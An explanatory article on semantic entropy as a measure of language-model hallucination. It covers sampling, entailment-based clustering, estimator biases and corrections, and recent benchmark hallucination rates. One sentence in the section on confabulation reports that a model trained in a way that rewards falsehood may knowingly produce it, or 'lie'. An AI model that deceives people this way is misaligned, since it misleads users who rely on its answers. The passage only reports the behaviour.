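# Semantic entropy as a measure of hallucination in language models, and whether tagging the context reduces it

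## Hallucination, confabulation and entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a language model's answers varies when someone asks it the same question repeatedly. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers to each question and used how much the meanings varied to predict which questions a model was likely to get wrong. When asked which European country has fado as its national music, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, answered Portugal every time in the examples printed in the paper. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, it gave conflicting answers. One was that the protein regulates the cell's internal skeleton, another that it blocks an enzyme that helps to shuffle DNA, and another that it promotes the breakdown of fats in the liver. STARD10 transfers lipids, so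 the answer about fats is the closest. All of these answers read as smoothly as the one about fado, so a reader who saw only one would have no warning that it might be wrong.

One claim based on this measure is that high semantic entropy, given the input, goes with hallucination, and that adding explicitly tagged context lowers both. The input is everything the model receives before it answers, meaning the question plus any context. Context is text that someone adds to the question, such as a passage that may contain the answer. A context tag is an explicit marker, such as "(source 3626)", that identifies a piece of that text or its origin. The part of the claim about context combines several effects that may not occur together. Entropy can fall without hallucination falling, because ten answers can share the same wrong meaning. And where a tagged passage does reduce errors, the whole reduction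 may come from the passage rather than the tag.

### Why one question gets different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens it has already produced. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, break the probability of a sentence down in this way. For an input $x$ and an answer of three tokens, $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$, the product is

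$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = P(t_1 \mid x) \times P(t_2 \mid x, t_1) \times P(t_3 \mid x, t_1, t_2)$$

Sampling means drawing each token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2. Over many samples, about one answer in five will be Sydney. The answers vary because each draw is random, even though the probabilities stay the same.

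Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. At temperature $T$, the software in effect raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the Australian example, a temperature of 0.5 moves the split from 80–20 to about 94–6, and a temperature of 2 moves it to 67–33. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the most probable token. The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. Changing it produces a new set of draws. If the seed and settings stay the same, the draws should repeat, although small rounding differences on real servers can still change an output.

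Agreement between samples means little without the sampling temperature. At temperature 0, a model that gives one answer a probability of 51% and another 49% will produce the first answer every time, so ten identical answers are no evidence of a strong preference.

### False, or only unsupported

"Hallucination" has two senses in this literature. Farquhar and colleagues cite a common definition, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and note that the word has since come to cover many other failures, including factual errors. Xiao and Wang stay close to the older sense because they studied models that describe a given picture or table. One of their captioning models reported a woman holding a cup and a cake in a photograph where candles in the background looked like cakes.

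Hallucination, in the broad sense, is fluent output that is false or that the supplied source does not support. The two faults often occur together, but not always. Suppose a passage wrongly states that fado is the national music of Spain. A model that reads it and answers "Spain" is faithful to the passage but wrong about the world, while a model that answers "Portugal" is right but has no support from the passage. When a question comes without context, only falsehood can be counted. When a passage is added, the experimenter has to choose which fault to count, and that choice can determine whether the passage appears to help.

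Some critics object that the word "hallucination" encourages people to think of a program as a mind. Farquhar and colleagues agree that such metaphors need care, but they keep the term because they think its wide adoption reflects a real and important phenomenon. They try to define part of that phenomenon more precisely.

### Wrong and arbitrary

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" focuses on confabulation, a kind of hallucination in which a model fluently makes claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. "Arbitrary" means that the answer is sensitive to irrelevant details such as the random seed. The paper gives the example of asking a model for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, which is a different mutation. A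 doctor could not tell from the wording which answer to trust.

The Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML) turns the definition into a practical test in a blog post with the same title as the group's paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The test is to ask the question again with a different random seed and see whether the answer changes.

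Other errors can look just like confabulations but have different causes. A model may have learned a common misconception from its training data. It may produce a falsehood because training rewarded it for doing so, a case in which Farquhar and colleagues say, in scare quotes, that the model "lies". It may also reason badly in a systematic way, or apply a pattern to a new setting where it no longer holds. These errors can recur in every sample, in which case asking again does not reveal them. Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to group all these errors together, and OATML explains that different mechanisms probably need different remedies. OATML also says that a user who relies on semantic entropy can be "moderately confident" of having ruled out a careless error, but should not take it as a guarantee of truth.

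The sotorasib case also shows that "wrong and arbitrary" combines a property of a single answer, being wrong, with a property of the whole set of answers the model might have given, being arbitrary. When a model's answers vary between G12C and G12D, the correct answer is as arbitrary as the incorrect one. A measure of spread can therefore flag the question as risky, but it cannot identify which sampled answers are wrong, and half of them will be right if the split is even.

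### Entropy

The usual way to put a number on spread is Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in a theory of communication. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, their entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The quantity $-\ln p$ is often called the surprise of an outcome with probability $p$. It is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as the outcome becomes less probable. Entropy is the average surprise, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

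A model that is certain to give one answer has $p = 1$, and since $\ln 1 = 0$, its entropy is 0. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers has an entropy of $-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.5 \ln 0.5) = \ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. In general, $n$ equally probable answers give $\ln n$, the maximum for $n$ answers, so ten give 2.30 nats. Uneven splits give values between 0 and $\ln n$. The model that favours Canberra over Sydney by 80 to 20 has an entropy of 0.50 nats. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to 0.22, and raising it to 2 increases it to 0.64, but neither changes what the model has learned about Australia.

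The formula does not refer to truth, so any link between entropy and hallucination has to come from how models behave. Xiao and Wang looked for such a link in 2021. They split the entropy of the model's next-token distribution into two parts, one from tokens that would suit the input and one from tokens that would be hallucinations. When the probability of hallucination is near zero, the second part must also be near zero. But a near-zero second part does not imply a low probability of hallucination, because a model that puts all its probability on a false token also has zero entropy. Xiao and Wang therefore state that no monotonic relationship can be derived, and they measured the relationship instead.

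One study measured entropy in four image-captioning models and labelled by hand whether the verbs in 400 captions from each model fitted the picture. Where the entropy at the verb was 0.8 or less, between 0 and 3% of the verbs were unsuitable, depending on the model. Where it was above 4.0, between 22 and 44% were. In a separate test, a model wrote sentences to describe tables from Wikipedia. Of the 5% of sentences with the lowest average entropy, 99% were faithful to the table, compared with 41% of the 5% with the highest. However, only 46% of those high-entropy sentences were fluent, so high entropy partly reflected a general breakdown of the writing rather than the smooth falsehoods that make hallucination hard to spot. The models were also small, and each performed only one task.

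Entropy over token strings can overstate uncertainty in free-form answers because it counts different wordings of the same answer as different outcomes. If "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" each had a probability of one third, that entropy would be 1.10 nats, even though all three answers name the same city. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before applying Shannon's formula, so it would be 0 in this case.

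Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well such a score separates wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How often current models guess

Models have improved greatly since these studies, but some of the best still answer many questions they should decline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis tracks this with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 open-answer questions on subjects including law, health, business, science and software engineering. Each model gets one attempt at each question, without tools.

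Alongside a net score and an accuracy figure, the firm publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of all answers that are false. The benchmark's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines it as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial answers} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate excludes correct answers and measures how often the remaining responses are wrong answers rather than partial answers or abstentions (replies that decline to answer). The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

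| Model and effort setting | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 28 October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 28 October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 17 November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 17 November 2026 | 59% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or a little under 5% of the whole test. Claude Opus 5.5 gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions it did not get right, and had a net score of 48 on a scale that credits right answers and subtracts wrong ones. Together, these figures imply that it got about 65% of all questions right and 17% wrong. Opus 5.5 therefore answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave between three and four times as many wrong answers.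 Much of the difference comes from how readily each model declines to answer.

The rate can also rise as a model answers more questions correctly, because the remaining questions are fewer and harder. A model that answered 90% of the questions correctly, got 6% wrong and declined 4% would have a hallucination rate of 60%. This may partly explain why GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table even though, by Artificial Analysis' count, only Claude Fable 5.2 answers a larger share of questions correctly. The questions are also deliberately hard, and the current version dropped those that had become too easy to separate the models, so none of these figures estimates how often a model errs in everyday use.

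The benchmark measures whether answers are false, not whether a source supports them, because the models answer from memory without a passage to draw on. Each question gets a single attempt, so a wrong answer that would have changed on a second try counts the same as one the model would have repeated every time.

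## How semantic entropy is computed

### From wordings to meanings

Entropy over token strings does more than exaggerate uncertainty. It can give the same score to a model that is nearly certain and to a model that is torn between two answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, the paper that introduced semantic entropy, illustrate this with two sets of invented probabilities for the capital of France. In one set, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. In the other, "Paris" has 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats both times. Yet without Rome in the list, the chance of an answer that names Paris is 0.9, and the entropy over the two cities is only 0.33 nats. (The paper prints 0.31 and 0.16, which are these values divided by the number of outcomes.)

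The definition follows from the example. Let $x$ be the input, $s$ a string of tokens, and $c$ the set of all strings that express one meaning. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of its phrasings,

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

and semantic entropy is Shannon's entropy applied to these sums:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is defined for a single input, not for any one answer or as an average over many questions. Changing the question, the instructions or the accompanying passage gives a new distribution over meanings and so a new entropy.

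Entropy over strings equals semantic entropy plus the average entropy of the wording within each meaning. In the example without Rome, 0.62 of the 0.94 nats come from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris", and the rest from the choice between Paris and London. Semantic entropy therefore never exceeds the entropy over strings, and the two are equal only when each meaning has a single phrasing.

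### Drawing the answers

A model can produce too many different sentences to list, so researchers estimate semantic entropy from a sample. Farquhar and colleagues ask the model to answer in a single brief but complete sentence and draw ten answers at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. They restrict each token to the 50 most probable options (top-K sampling) and, within those, to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to 90% (nucleus sampling). The resulting entropy therefore describes a trimmed distribution, which is somewhat more concentrated than the model's own.

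They then draw one more answer at a temperature of 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best answer, and check it against the reference answer. The entropy is computed only from the other ten answers, so a high score reflects variation among those ten, while the error it "detects" is in the low-temperature answer.

Farquhar and colleagues did not find the method particularly sensitive to sampling details. Kuhn and colleagues, who worked with the older OPT models, found that temperature mattered a good deal and that 0.5 was best for detecting errors. Lower temperatures gave more accurate answers but too little variety to measure. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage accompanying the question, and no method could reliably sort those by meaning.

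### The entailment test

The method groups two answers together if they pass a test called bidirectional entailment, which checks that they mean the same thing by requiring each to entail the other. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" pass the test. "Fado comes from Lisbon" and "Fado comes from Portugal" fail it, because something that comes from Portugal need not come from Lisbon.

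The entailment test has to take the question into account. The word "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?", but not on its own, because a bare name asserts nothing.

A second language model, the judge, carries out the test. It receives the question and two answers and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. It then repeats this with the answers in reverse order. The answers count as equivalent only if both labels are "entailment". OATML's researchers generally found this task much easier for a model than answering the original question, so a judge can be useful even when it cannot answer that question correctly.

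### Sorting ten answers into clusters

The sorting procedure is greedy, meaning that it never moves an answer after placing it. The first answer starts a semantic cluster. The procedure then uses the entailment test to compare each later answer with the first member of each existing cluster. The answer joins the cluster it matches, or starts a new one if it matches none.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers when asked for the capital of Australia:

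| Order | Answer | Result of the tests | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra is the capital of Australia. | no cluster exists yet | A |
| 2 | The capital is Canberra. | matches 1 | A |
| 3 | It's Sydney. | differs from 1 | B |
| 4 | Australia's capital city is Canberra. | matches 1 | A |
| 5 | Sydney is Australia's capital. | differs from 1, matches 3 | B |
| 6 | Canberra. | matches 1 | A |
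| 7 | That would be Melbourne. | differs from 1 and 3 | C |
| 8 | The Australian capital is Canberra. | matches 1 | A |
| 9 | The capital of Australia is Sydney. | differs from 1, matches 3 | B |
| 10 | It is Canberra. | matches 1 | A |

The clusters have six, three and one members. If the share of answers in each cluster stands for the probability of its meaning, the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

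If every wording counted as a separate outcome, the same ten answers would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats.

Sorting the ten answers took 12 comparisons, or 24 calls to the judge, since each comparison runs in both directions. The number of comparisons ranges from nine, when all ten answers agree, to 45, when they all differ and every pair must be compared. The procedure therefore takes the most computation on questions where the model is least consistent. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the whole calculation takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer.

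The shortcut of checking only one member of each cluster relies on transitivity, meaning that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. This holds for true sameness of meaning but may not hold for the labels of a judge that makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their judge sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the clusters might depend on the order in which the answers are processed. They inspected the output and found no noticeable problem from this.

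### Weighing the clusters

The Australian example used discrete semantic entropy, which estimates the probability of a meaning by counting answers. If cluster $i$ holds $n_i$ of the $M$ sampled answers,

$$\text{DSE}(x) = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{M} \ln \frac{n_i}{M}$$

This version needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues devised it because GPT-4's token probabilities were not available when they ran their experiments, and found that it performed about as well as their main estimator.

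However, counting gives a coarse estimate. Ten answers have only 42 possible combinations of cluster sizes, and the lowest entropy above zero is 0.33 nats, for a split of nine to one. If a model gives one meaning 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, the true entropy is 0.20 nats, but ten samples will miss the rarer meaning about 60% of the time and give an estimate of zero. Missed meanings also lower the estimate on average. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that discrete semantic entropy from typical sample sizes underestimates the value obtained from 100 samples and token probabilities.

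The main estimator in the 2024 paper computes the probability of each sampled answer from its token probabilities. It adds up the answer probabilities within each cluster and divides each sum by the total over all clusters, so that the results sum to 1. It then applies Shannon's formula as before.

There is a complication with length. The probability of a string is a product of numbers below 1, so it shrinks as the string grows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of ten tokens has a probability of 0.35 and an answer of twenty tokens has 0.12, although the model was equally sure of each word. Length normalisation removes this effect by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. For an answer with $N$ tokens, the weight becomes

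$$w(s) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

which is 0.9 for both answers. These weights are no longer probabilities of anything, and their sum within a cluster can exceed 1, which is why the division by the total is essential.

In the Australian case, suppose the length-normalised weight is 0.8 for each Canberra answer, 0.5 for each Sydney answer and 0.4 for the Melbourne answer. The cluster totals are 4.8, 1.5 and 0.4. Dividing by their sum, 6.7, gives shares of 0.72, 0.22 and 0.06, and an entropy of 0.74 nats instead of 0.90. Sampling had already produced more answers with the more probable meaning, and the weights increase that meaning's share further.

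Farquhar and colleagues concede that length normalisation has "little theoretical justification", though it helped in their preliminary experiments. Using it means assuming that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this can be wrong, since a long reply to a trivia question that calls for only a word or two may well be a sign of uncertainty. In their experiments, normalisation had a large effect on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and none on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions answered from memory.

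The 2023 paper used another formula, the average surprise over the clusters:

$$\text{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of clusters. The paper calls this estimator unbiased, but as written it gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. For two meanings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it returns 1.20 nats, while the definition gives 0.33. Averaging over the sampled answers would avoid the problem, because common meanings recur in the sample. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) does average over the sampled answers, and uses neither length normalisation nor division by the total. In the blog post, Farquhar and colleagues say that their switch to probability-weighted clusters gave much better results. They also fixed bugs in how the earlier code handled tokens, which had made the 2023 results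 much worse than they should have been.

The base of the logarithm also varies. The chemist Joshua Schrier, who rebuilt the method in *Detecting LLM confabulations with semantic entropy* (2024), noticed that the worked example in the supplement to the 2024 paper uses base 10. In base 10, the Australian example scores 0.39 instead of 0.90. Changing the base does not change how questions rank by uncertainty, but it does change which ones exceed a fixed threshold. A semantic entropy of 0.5 may therefore represent different amounts of variation in two papers.

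### Which model should judge

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a Microsoft model further trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with entailment labels. It has about 400 million parameters, so it is small next to the models under test, and each comparison takes less compute than generating a single token from the largest of them. To check its accuracy, they labelled 300 samples by hand from each of two datasets. DeBERTa agreed with the human labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. Its accuracy was 61% on the garbled answers that OPT produced at temperature 1.5.

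Because the procedure chains comparisons together, even a judge with 92.7% accuracy per comparison will often make at least one mistake. The Australian example needed 12 comparisons, and if mistakes were independent, the judge would get all 12 right only about 40% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster on awkward questions, which would leave more of the easy questions without any.

For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, and prompted it with the question and both answers. Its labels agreed well with those of human raters and led to good error detection. A general-purpose model can also handle text unlike DeBERTa's training data. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) used DeBERTa for question answering but a prompted Mistral model for unfinished sentences, since classifiers such as DeBERTa are trained on complete ones.

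The general model is not clearly better on ordinary answers. McCabe and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on 131 questions with several right answers each, such as "Name a continent on Earth". They generated 100 answers to each question, and a person sorted the answers by meaning. On questions where that person found more than one meaning, a newer version of DeBERTa matched the human sorting on 85% of pairs, and GPT-4o-mini on 84%. GPT-4o-mini did better on normalised mutual information, which compares whole groupings on a scale from 0 to 1, scoring 0.72 against DeBERTa's 0.64. DeBERTa got these results without being given the question. McCabe and colleagues chose it for their main experiments because it cost less. Small entailment models remain in use, and *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* uses the same DeBERTa model as the 2023 paper.

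For very short answers, exact matching may group answers better than an entailment model does. *Anchor and Check* (2026) first grouped answers to TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, by exact match after normalising the text. When a small entailment model did the grouping instead, the AUROC of every method based on agreement between answers fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Exact matching puts paraphrases in separate groups, but short factual answers have few paraphrases, and exact matching never merges two different names.

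### Paragraphs

Testing whole paragraphs for equivalence would reveal little, because two paragraphs may agree on some claims and differ on others. Resampling each sentence does not work either. Farquhar and colleagues found that a resampled sentence in a biography might describe the person's family one time and profession the next. This variation reflects the order in which the model presents facts, not uncertainty about them.

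They developed an indirect procedure and tried it on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but had little detailed coverage elsewhere. The biographies contained 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim might answer, without giving away the facts in it.
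3. The model that wrote the paragraph answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. For each question, the software computes discrete semantic entropy over the three new answers plus the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the score for the claim.

Suppose a biography states that a chemist was born in Leeds. One of the questions might be "Where was she born?" If the three new answers are all "Leeds", they form one cluster with the original claim and the entropy is 0. If they are "Leeds", "York" and "Hull", the clusters have two, one and one members and the entropy is 1.04 nats. The maximum for four items is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. Including the original claim guards against questions that have drifted from their subject, because three answers that agree with each other but not with the claim still give 0.56 nats.

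Writing the questions was the weakest step. Some questions missed an obvious part of the claim, so the researchers ran the question-writing prompt twice, generating three questions each time. Entropy also has to be computed separately for each question. Schrier's version pooled the answers to all six questions about one claim before clustering, so "Fordham University" and "Chemistry" counted as conflicting answers even though they were answers to different questions.

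Strict bidirectional entailment is too demanding here. A claim such as "She was born in Leeds in 1950" entails the answer "Leeds", but "Leeds" does not entail the year. Farquhar and colleagues returned to DeBERTa for this task because it gave better detection on their training examples. To offset DeBERTa's tendency to miss matches, they loosened the test to a condition they call "non-defeating", which counts two texts as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

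The looser test is not transitive, even with a perfect judge. "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", but those two dates contradict each other. The entropy therefore depends on the order in which the answers are processed. If "1998" is processed first, both dates match it, so all three answers share a cluster and the entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" is processed first, "1998" joins its cluster but "3 March 1998" starts a new one, and the entropy is 0.64 nats.

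### How fine a difference counts

The strict test can also separate dates that agree. When asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but the year does not entail the full date, so the test put the answers in two clusters and the method marked the question as a likely confabulation. The reference answer was 1998, and all three answers printed in the paper agreed with it. One gave the year and two gave the full date, so the split produces an entropy of 0.64 nats, although a reader who only wanted the year would see no disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as overly sensitive clustering, but note that the difference between a day and a year would matter in some contexts.

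Another of their printed examples had the opposite result. Asked which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants, the same model answered "industrial" in some samples and "heavy industrial" in another. Heavy industry is part of industry, much as a day is part of a year, but these answers were put in one cluster. The method has no setting for how much detail counts, so that depends on how the judge happens to classify each pair.

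Judges also merge answers that differ in substance. The OATML blog post describes a case in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to the question of what encephalitis is an inflammation of. The difference matters here because the central nervous system also includes the spinal cord. If half the answers had been "brain" and half "central nervous system", the correct entropy would have been 0.69 nats, but merging them would have given 0. The blog post strongly recommends checking real examples before using the method in production.

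*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how mistakenly splitting one meaning inflates the apparent disagreement, while merging different meanings hides it. In a sample of ten, a single mistake can change the entropy considerably. In the Australian example, wrongly separating one Canberra answer from the other five raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.17 nats, and wrongly merging Melbourne with Sydney lowers it to 0.67.

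Hedging often causes answers with the same meaning to be put in different clusters. Schrier asked GPT-4o ten times who makes the best pizza on Arthur Avenue, a street in the Bronx, and used the same model as the judge. It put an answer saying "opinions vary, but many people believe" that Full Moon Pizzeria is best in a different cluster from two plainer answers that named the same place. It also separated two answers that both named Zero Otto Nove. This produced nine clusters and an entropy of 2.16 nats, whereas sorting the answers by the restaurants they name gives seven clusters and 1.83 nats. Both scores are high, as they should be for a question without an agreed answer. On a question with a firm answer, the same splitting could make hedged phrasing look like uncertainty.

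Abstentions cause a similar problem. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a large version of DeBERTa clustered answers with 94% accuracy, based on an audit in which Claude 4.5 checked the clusters and people reviewed its verdicts. Most of the errors came from DeBERTa separating long replies that expressed the same lack of knowledge in different words. Ten abstentions have an entropy of 0 if they share a cluster and 2.30 nats if each is in its own. In the biography experiment, Farquhar and colleagues skipped the calculation and assigned the maximum score whenever more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". A model that consistently declines to answer can therefore receive either the lowest or the highest score, depending on the software.

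Some of these problems have no correct solution, because the right grouping depends on the purpose. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, calls the clustering of open-ended answers "inherently underdetermined". It instructs the judge to group answers with the same core clinical idea, such as the same diagnosis or class of drug, and to ignore differences in detail. The paper argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. That is fair for ranking questions under one fixed rule, but comparing two inputs needs more care, because changing the input can change how detailed the answers are. If a passage about BSkyB gave the full launch date, all ten answers might repeat it. The entropy would then fall to zero, even if every answer had named the right year without the passage.

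## Estimating it with fewer samples or from internal states

Even with perfect clustering, ten answers give an inaccurate estimate of how a model spreads its probability over meanings. Suppose a model's possible answers to a question have 20 equally probable meanings. The true semantic entropy is ln 20, or 3.00 nats. Ten answers can form at most ten clusters, so the estimate cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Usually some of the ten answers share a meaning, which lowers the average estimate to about 2.01 nats.

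Estimates of low entropies are also inaccurate, because ten answers often miss a rarer meaning. With a 90–10 split between two meanings, the true value is 0.325 nats, but the estimate is zero about 35% of the time. About a quarter of the time, the rarer meaning turns up at least twice and the estimate is 0.50 or more. These overestimates only partly offset the zeros, so the average estimate is 0.27.

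The cause is the same in both cases. Counting assigns zero probability to any meaning that was not sampled and gives its share to the meanings that were. Even a small amount of missing probability can matter a great deal. In an example from *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025), 1,000 draws from a distribution with an entropy of 4.37 nats missed symbols with a combined probability under 5%, yet those symbols accounted for most of the shortfall in the estimated entropy.

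McCabe and colleagues found that the version of semantic entropy that uses token probabilities underestimates the true value by almost as much as the version that counts answers, because both normalize over only the clusters in the sample.

The shortfall can change the AUROC, which depends only on ranking, because it varies between questions and leaves many tied at zero. It can also distort comparisons between two inputs. If a passage reduced 20 equally probable meanings to one, the true drop would be 3.00 nats, but ten samples would show an average drop of about 2.01 nats.

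### Allowing for unseen meanings

The Miller–Madow correction, from the 1950s, adds $(k-1)/2n$ to the estimate when $n$ answers form $k$ clusters, so it adds nothing when all the answers agree. For the ten answers about Australia's capital, which split six, three and one, it raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.00. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) applies the correction to multiple-choice questions, where the chosen letter defines the cluster.

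McCabe and colleagues borrowed a different method from ecology. A biologist who traps ten animals and finds several species only once can infer that there are probably more species to find. In the same way, the number of clusters with a single answer, $f_1$, gives an estimate of how much of the distribution the sample covers, $\hat{C} = 1 - f_1/n$. The corrected entropy is

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \ln(\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n}$$

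where $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of answers in cluster $i$. Multiplying by $\hat{C}$ leaves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning of that size appears in the sample at all, so dividing by it gives more weight to rare meanings, which stand in for others like them that did not come up. In the Australian example only Melbourne appears once, so the coverage is 0.9 and the corrected entropy is 1.06 nats.

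The formula fails when all ten answers differ, because the estimated coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore added another estimate of the number of meanings, based on the entailment model's probabilities for each pair of answers instead of its final labels. They use the larger of the two estimates, or only the new one when every answer differs.

The new correction was tested on five models with up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, with the entropy from 100 samples taken as the true value. It had the lowest average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The gain was largest where answers varied most. For Mistral 7B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73, while for Gemma 3 on HotpotQA it fell only from 0.09 to 0.06. The correction can also overestimate the entropy, as it did on three questions where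 a very rare second meaning appeared among the first ten answers.

More accurate entropy estimates helped less in finding wrong answers. In a ranking of eleven methods, the corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, and both uncorrected versions came between seventh and eleventh. The estimated number of meanings, used without any entropy calculation, ranked between first and fourth. Entropy over strings, which semantic entropy was meant to improve on, came third or fourth, so grouping answers by meaning does not guarantee better detection.

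*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) replaced the coverage estimate with a self-consistent one. The method looks for a missing probability $m$ such that, if unseen meanings had total probability $m$, a sample of that size would be expected to miss about $m$. In simulations with ten samples from 72 distributions, it had the lowest average error whenever there were more categories than samples. A variant came third in a comparison of methods for detecting wrong answers from language models.

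The missing probability can also be estimated from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of the distinct answers in the sample and treat the remainder as unknown. Their example is a question about whose coronation a William Walton march was written for. The sampled answers have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in the other, but their relative probabilities are the same. Ordinary semantic entropy is 1.07 nats in both scenarios because normalising removes the difference in totals. The new measure gives 1.27 nats in the first and 1.52 nats in the second.

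This can separate questions that would otherwise tie at zero. Falcon 40B's semantic entropy was zero both when it wrongly named Charles Dickens as the creator of Sergeant Cuff, a Wilkie Collins character, and when it correctly gave "albedo" as the term for how much light a heavenly body reflects. The new measure gave 0.33 nats for the wrong answer and 0.19 for the right one. With five samples per question, it beat each of seven other methods in most of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It needs token probabilities and works only for short answers, because any particular long sentence is so improbable that nearly all the probability would count as unknown.

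### Varying the number of answers

A corrected estimate is still a single number, with no indication of how reliable it is. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, treat the entropy itself as uncertain. They begin with a belief about how probable each meaning is, update it after every answer, and take the average entropy under the updated belief. If there are $K$ possible meanings and $c_j$ of the $N$ answers have meaning $j$, the average is

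$$E[h] = \psi(1 + K\alpha + N) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(\alpha + c_j + 1)$$

Here $\alpha$ acts like a number of imaginary answers added to each meaning before sampling, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. With two possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, three identical answers give an entropy of 0.42 nats and ten give 0.25. Using only the observed frequencies would give zero in both cases, although ten matching answers are much better evidence of low entropy than three.

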